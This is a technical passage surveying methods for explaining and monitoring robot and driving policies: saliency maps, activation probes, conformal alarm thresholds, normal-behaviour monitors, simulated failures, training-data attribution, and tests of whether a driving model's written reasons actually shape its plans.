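A saliency map can look convincing even if it reveals nothing about the policy. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test.

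The outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores changed completely. A developer judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the images. When a picture contains only one prominent object, a map from almost any network may highlight it. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the answer, guided backpropagation also passed. The objection is therefore a good reason to test each method on the kind of images the robot will see, but it doesn't rule out attribution in general. It also applies less to masking methods, which measure how the network itself responds when part of the image is missing.

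### Cues that nobody suspects

For safety, the more serious problem is finding a bad cue that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods can do this. They trained some classifiers to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the X-rays of one age group. Gradient-based maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but gave little sign of the problem when it wasn't. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for classifiers that didn't rely on it, which would be a false alarm. When the false cue was a blurred background, none of the gradient-based methods revealed it reliably.

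They then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Gradient-based maps lowered it only to 3, the middle of the scale, and the rating was no lower among people who had been warned about possible false cues.

Both kinds of cue occur in robotics. The dashboard light is like the hospital tag, because a map can reveal it only if the developer happens to check an image in which the light is on. The camera angle that π0 used to infer which task to perform is more like the blurred background, because it affects the whole image and a map has no single region to highlight.

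*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Yang and colleagues' statistics also avoid part of the problem, since nobody has to recognise the cue by eye. But fitting them requires recorded failures, so they are least useful for a cue that has not yet caused one.

### Stories that nobody tested

Even an accurate saliency map can lead people to a wrong explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, only 3 of which the researchers had backed up with further evidence.

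Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations of this kind by changing the games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting didn't move with it as it should have if that explanation were right.

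In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score made the agent play worse, by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the maps stayed nearly the same. The agent depended on the score display, but the maps couldn't show how, or how much a given change would hurt its play.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and then testing those explanations by experiment. Robot developers can run these experiments in the simulators they already have. If a map highlights a poster on the wall, they can remove the poster and run the policy again. *VLA-Trace* similarly hid parts of the scene and measured task success. For π0.5, hiding the target object caused the largest drop, while the older OpenVLA's success fell more when the robot itself was hidden.

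Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) also object in *xSRL* that a saliency map explains one decision, while an accident may result from a long series of them. In their user study, people understood risky behaviour better from a summary of the whole policy than from explanations of single decisions. A developer could partly address this by calculating maps throughout a rollout, but that would take considerable computation.

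### What an image map leaves out

The cause of a failure may lie outside the image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examined why π0.5 often reaches for the wrong place when testers move its target. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, by helping the network find the named object, or directly, by acting on the movement. In 200 rollouts with a moved target, the arm reached the target 29 times. Blocking the direct route raised this to 64, and blocking the route through the image reduced it to zero.

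The policy could therefore use the image to some extent to find the target, but the instruction's direct influence often overrode what the image showed. An image map couldn't have revealed this because it doesn't score the instruction. Scoring the instruction too, as Jain and colleagues did, would help, but a single share for language still wouldn't separate the two routes. In the original scenes, the arm reached the target in 199 of 200 rollouts even without the direct route, so tests there wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

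Attribution also explains a model's output only on the inputs that somebody supplies. A developer could calculate attribution maps for a million images of clear streets without learning how a car will respond to heavy smoke. The developer would first have to think of smoke and obtain or generate suitable images. The quickest test would then be to run the planner on those images and check the path it plans, and an attribution map could help explain a bad result.

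## Warnings from internal activations and training-data attribution

Researchers also look for warnings in the policy's activations, the numbers its network calculates while turning camera images and an instruction into motor commands. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as an upcoming failure, from these numbers. Probes can separate failed rollouts from successful ones fairly well, sometimes even on tasks missing from their training data. But most probes have to learn from recorded failures, and there are few recordings of rare accidents. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, has a similar problem, because developers usually have to see a behaviour before they can trace it to training examples.

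### Training a probe

Developers first run the policy many times, record its activations at every step and label each rollout as a success or failure. If *eₜ* is the list of activations at step *t*, the simplest probe calculates a warning score

sₜ = σ(w · eₜ + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the score tends to be high in failed rollouts and low in successful ones. The policy itself doesn't change. Other probes use a small neural network, sometimes with a memory of earlier steps.

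Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a single probe on many tasks. In their plots of π0-FAST's activations, failing rollouts from different tasks moved into the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one example, the activations entered this zone when the arm dropped a pot. If failures on different tasks produce similar activations, a probe may detect failures on tasks it was not trained on. The probe adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

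SAFE treats every step of a failed rollout as an example of failure, including the steps after the mistake. A probe could then learn to recognize a dropped cup and warn too late. To avoid this, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe only on the steps before the mistake. The paper measures the share of failures the probe caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing would score at most 20%. In simulated tests that required an unfamiliar skill, the probe scored 39%, compared with 30% for a SAFE probe. On a real arm with an unfamiliar task, it scored only 26%. A language model watched the videos and labeled the time of each mistake, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

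All these labels record whether the robot finished its task. In SafeStage, about 71% of successful rollouts were unsafe, and a probe trained on ordinary success labels would learn to classify those rollouts as normal. Developers who want a probe to warn of unsafe events, such as a bottle breaking, have to label those events in the training data.

### A threshold from past successes

Developers have to choose how high a probe's score must be to set off an alarm. Many use conformal prediction, which sets this threshold from successful rollouts that were kept out of training. With 99 such rollouts, for example, they record the highest score in each and set the threshold at the 95th lowest. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

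In general, with *n* successful rollouts and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the value in position

(n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up, counting from the lowest. This works for any distribution of scores. A target of 1 false alarm in 10,000 rollouts requires at least 9,999 successful rollouts. Gu and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes over the course of the rollout.

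The guarantee limits only false alarms. A probe that produced random numbers would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new rollouts together wouldn't change their joint probability. If the robot moves to a darker room and every score rises, half of its successful rollouts might set off the alarm, and the original calculation wouldn't show this.

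Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often such thresholds met their targets in 14 test runs that split the data differently. On familiar tasks, a standard conformal threshold kept false alarms within the target in 57–71% of runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over many calibration sets, so a threshold from a single set can miss the target. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the threshold met its target in at most 21% of runs.

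Their own method sets a threshold only if the calibration data give 90% joint confidence that false alarms stay below one limit and that the share of failures caught in time stays above another. For most targets, it set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. When it set one, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. Getting no threshold is useful before deployment because the developer learns that the monitor isn't good enough yet. But the method needs failed rollouts for calibration as well as training.

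They also calculate that at least 58–71% of alarms would be real, depending on the target, but only because failures were common in their data. If failures were rare, nearly all alarms would be false, as with the attribution scores for self-driving planners.

### High AUROC and low precision in OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, 20 times each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure and tested how well it picked out the last 15. Within the failed rollouts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A measure of how much the policy's actions varied when the image moved slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

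The probe did much worse on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), scoring 0.352. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of pre-failure steps that get a warning. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall.

Suppose a failed rollout has 500 steps, 16 of which fall just before the failure. An alarm that catches 14 of those 16 steps and goes off in only 5% of the other 484 still gives about 24 false warnings, so only 14 of its 38 warnings, or 37%, are correct. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC accounts for how heavily ordinary steps outnumber pre-failure steps. An AUPRC of 0.352 is still far better than chance, since random warnings in this example would score about 0.03.

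Both figures come from steps within failed rollouts, so they show that the probe can detect roughly when a failure is near in a rollout that will fail, but not that it can predict which rollouts will fail. The training and test rollouts also shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe's performance may come partly from matching situations in its training data. Mahato and Ren say that their results don't demonstrate prediction on independent rollouts.

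Shifting the camera image instead of covering part of it lowered the same probe's AUROC to 0.689. The probe had therefore learned something more general than the presence of a black rectangle, but much of its accuracy depended on the type of disturbance. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 rollouts, so there was nothing for the probe to detect.

In a separate check, they set the threshold so that 5% of steps in rollouts with a normal image exceeded it. The probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with a normal image in the main test. But a robot that stopped at each warning would stop about three times per task on average, which few people would want.

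### Probes on flow-based policies

OpenVLA produces an action piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. Many newer policies, including π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement over several steps. Developers must therefore choose where in this process to read the activations. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, takes them from the last step, just before the network calculates its final adjustment to the movement.

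In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the SAFE probes on several policies, using only the first quarter of each rollout. Gu and colleagues had used the whole rollout, which credits a probe for noticing a failure after it has happened. The table gives the AUROC of the simpler SAFE probe in both studies. All the policies except OpenVLA and π0-FAST use flow matching.

| Policy | Study | Part of rollout used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
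|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Gu and colleagues | Whole | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | Gu and colleagues | Whole | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0 | Gu and colleagues | Whole | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0, SIMPLER tasks | Gu and colleagues | Whole | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π0 | Huang and colleagues | First quarter | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GR00T | Huang and colleagues | First quarter | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| π0.5, short tasks | Huang and colleagues | First quarter | 0.74 | 0.71 |

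Probes can work on flow-based policies, but early warnings on unfamiliar tasks are much less reliable. For π0, they were only slightly better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues suspect that activations mix the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so that a probe partly learns what the training tasks look like. Their own detector uses only the policy's commands, so a developer could use it on a policy whose internal workings are secret. It measures how much each new plan differs from the previous one where the two overlap, and how large the commanded movements are. On unfamiliar tasks with π0, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the SAFE probe.

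However, Podolinsky and colleagues got the opposite result. In their five simulated tests on unfamiliar tasks, ActProbe caught fewer failures in time than either SAFE probe. Each team found its own method best in most of its tests on unfamiliar tasks, so developers would be wise to compare several methods on their own robot.

### How many failures a probe needs

Gu and colleagues left out a task that involved picking up a drink can because π0 succeeded at it 98% of the time, which left too few failures. This was reasonable for their experiment, but a robot that is ready for use should succeed that often on every task, and would then provide too few failures on all of them.

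The researchers collected 30 failures on each of 13 tasks for their tests on a real arm, 390 in all. A policy that fails once in 10,000 rollouts would need about 3.9 million rollouts to produce that many. To show with 95% confidence that the finished probe catches at least 90% of failures, testers need it to catch 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At the same failure rate, collecting 29 failures takes about 290,000 rollouts.

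Developers can train a probe on staged or common failures, but a probe that has learned to recognise missed grasps may not recognise a robot arm about to hit a child. Policies struggle for the same reason in conditions their training data barely covers.

### Monitors that learn from normal behaviour

Some monitors avoid the shortage by learning only what success looks like. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains. They used only successful demonstrations, in which the correct answer follows from the time left. If the average successful rollout lasts μ seconds, the warning score at time *t* is

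estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds, so 25% of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe's estimate is 60%, the score is the difference, 0.35, and the robot is probably stuck. The AUROC was 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. This is good for a method that needs no examples of failure, but the method detects delays, so it might miss an arm that knocks over a glass and still finishes on time.

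Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, need no extra training at all. They prove that if only one action fits the situation, an ideal flow-matching policy moves from random numbers to that action in a straight line at constant speed. They therefore measure how much the path bends. If *vₜ* is the velocity at step *t* and the path has *p* steps, the score is

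p × Σ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ / Σ‖vₜ‖

It is zero for a straight path and rises when the policy is uncertain between several actions or receives unfamiliar input. Uncertainty between actions can be harmless, however, and for π0.5 it appeared mostly near contact, for example when the policy had to time the closing of the gripper.

*RAPT*, by Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), monitors a humanoid robot through its body sensors instead of its policy's activations. A network trained on normal simulated movement reconstructs the sensor readings and estimates how much each one usually varies. The alarm goes off if one reading, or the average over all of them, is much less likely than anything in a calibration run. Before testing it on a real robot, the researchers recalibrated the alarm with three one-minute runs of normal movement.

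They then staged 63 runs with problems such as pushes, collisions, extra weight and motor faults. RAPT, combined with a simple check for readings outside their normal range, caught 56 of them (89%). The best of the other detectors that they could run on all the data caught 18. The combination of RAPT and the range check gave one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a ten-minute run. With so few normal runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28% per run. The result is still impressive, because the detector had no examples of failure to learn from. But it detects unusual movement, which isn't always dangerous, and it could miss something dangerous that a robot does while moving normally.

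### Failures made in simulation

Developers can also produce the missing failures in a simulator. In *TAIL-Safe* (2026), Ahmed and Begum reconstructed a robot's workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task while moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of these rollouts failed, giving them roughly 200 failures per task without risking the robot.

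Their monitor scores each moment on whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network combines these into a safety margin, *h*, which is negative when the task is in trouble. A second network, *Q*, learns to predict the worst margin in the rest of the rollout:

Q(now) = min[h(now), γ × Q(next step)]

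Here γ slightly discounts later steps. If the margins ahead are 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, then *Q* is about −0.2, because a good grasp later doesn't make up for a collision on the way. When *Q* falls below zero, the system adjusts the robot's action in the direction that raises it fastest.

In two tasks on a real arm with disturbed objects, the policy succeeded in 20–25% of trials without the monitor and in all 50 trials per task with it. Even with no failures in 50 trials, each task's failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The 25% success rate without the monitor also needs explaining, since 50 trials can't produce exactly that figure.

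The failures here were common, and the researchers knew how to cause them. The monitor's predictions become unreliable beyond 5 cm or 30 degrees. Ahmed and Begum also report that the simulator predicted success for 8% of real grasp failures, so the monitor may underestimate the risk of failure during contact.

A comparison method, which used disagreement among five copies of the policy as a warning, had an AUROC of only 0.525 because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Any method that relies on a policy's uncertainty could miss such confident mistakes.

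### Using a monitor before deployment

An alarm that goes off in a customer's kitchen may prevent an accident, but it comes too late to help decide whether the robot should have been there. Before deployment, developers can treat the policy, the monitor and the response to an alarm as one system and test them together in simulation. Let *p* be the failure probability without the monitor, *c* the share of failures it catches in time, and *r* the share of those that the response prevents. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *h* now the chance that an unnecessary response causes harm. If failures are rare, the chance of harm per rollout is about

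p(1 − cr) + fh

If the policy fails in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, and *c* and *r* are both 90%, the monitor reduces these failures from 10 to about 2 in 100,000 rollouts. But if 5% of rollouts have a false alarm and 1 in 1,000 unnecessary stops causes harm, the stops add 5 in 100,000, for a total of 7. If 1 in 500 stops caused harm, the total would be 12, and the robot would be safer without the monitor. This is a concern for a humanoid, which can fall over if it stops mid-step.

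A warning score can also guide a search for failures, for example as the danger score in subset simulation. It might rise before a car swerves off an empty road, even if there was no near miss beforehand. However, a probe trained on known failures will tend to steer the search towards similar ones.

For either use, the monitor must behave similarly in simulation and reality. Simulated images can change a policy's activations even when they don't change its actions, so developers should compare the monitor's scores in paired simulated and real rollouts before relying on them. A difference between the simulated and real scores can also be informative. While setting up their robot, Munn and colleagues found that RAPT flagged badly tuned wrist motors that had otherwise gone unnoticed.

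### Tracing behaviour to training data

Suppose a policy handles mugs badly and a developer suspects a few poor demonstrations. The direct test is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and see what changes, but doing this for each of 10,000 demonstrations would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If *m* is a measure of behaviour, such as the success rate, removing training example *z* from a set of *n* changes it by approximately

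Δm ≈ (1/n) × ∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which moving the policy's settings increases its error on *z*, and ∇m measures how the behaviour responds to small changes in those settings. *H* is the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the settings would move if *z* were left out of training.

The simplest case is a model that learns only an average. Suppose 100 demonstrations close the gripper at an average height of 50 mm, and one of them closes it at 90 mm. The formula predicts that removing that demonstration would lower the average by (90 − 50)/100, or 0.40 mm. The true change is 0.404 mm. The estimate is much less reliable for a large neural network, where *H* is too big to calculate exactly and training rarely stops at a true minimum.

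*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to estimate how each robot demonstration affected a trained policy's results. The method runs the policy and records which rollouts succeed. Roughly, a demonstration scores higher if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and lower if it did the same for failed rollouts. On a set of simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen by these scores, matched the best existing results.

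*CUPID* therefore helps explain and repair failures that have occurred in the test rollouts. If a policy succeeds in every test rollout, the scores contain no information about which demonstration might cause an accident later.

### Exact replay of a driving agent's mistakes

For a very simple policy, developers can calculate the effect of removing training data exactly. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) used a simulated car that learns by trial and error and stores its knowledge in a table. Each entry, Q(s, a), is the estimated long-term value of action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the car receives a reward *r*, reaches a new situation *s′* and updates the entry:

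Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the size of the update, γ discounts future rewards, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s′*. The researchers logged every update, so they could replay the log with some updates left out. In one version, they left out what they call bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or passing too close to a pedestrian. In another, they kept these experiences but removed the penalties. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal in three of the six stages of training.

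| Stage | Full log | Without bad experiences | With bad experiences but no penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full route | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the versions differed by at most two drives. On the full route, the bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates. The researchers didn't try removing the same number of ordinary updates, so part of the effect may come from losing that much data.

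They also traced individual decisions in 47 situations shortly before an altered car failed, where the original car would have acted differently. For each situation, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences behind the original car's choice. In 46 of them, removing those experiences or their penalties made the original car choose the failing action. One experience was enough in 25 of the situations. In one case, the original car braked and steered left because driving straight on had taken it off the road in training episode 435, and without that experience it would have driven straight on.

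This explanation of why the original car avoided mistakes that the altered cars made is unusually precise, but it doesn't cover the seven drives on the full route in which the original car failed. Irfan and colleagues also didn't test whether the method could predict a new failure. Exact replay works only for policies stored as tables. Each training example can affect billions of parameters in a VLA, so developers would have to use estimates such as influence functions.

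Attribution might still give some warning of unseen failures. A developer could show a policy a clear glass and look for the demonstrations that most influenced its action. If none of them included a transparent object, the action would be a guess, and the developer would know to test the policy with glasses. Neither study used attribution this way.

### Written reasons

Some driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, such as "the pedestrian is about to cross, so slow down". Engineers can read this much more easily than activations, but it is useful as a warning only if it affects the plan. A model could learn to produce sensible reasons and good paths separately, and then a sensible reason would not be evidence that the path is safe.

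*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this by training driving models with different parts of their input missing. Removing the written reasoning had little effect on plan quality, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made the plans much worse. The models apparently relied mostly on this information to plan, and the reasoning was largely a by-product. This may not hold for models trained differently, so developers need to check each one.

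Testers can check in simulation whether a driving model's explanation affects its driving by editing the explanation before the model plans its path. If the car still slows down after they change "the pedestrian is about to cross" to "the road is clear", the original explanation didn't cause it to slow down.
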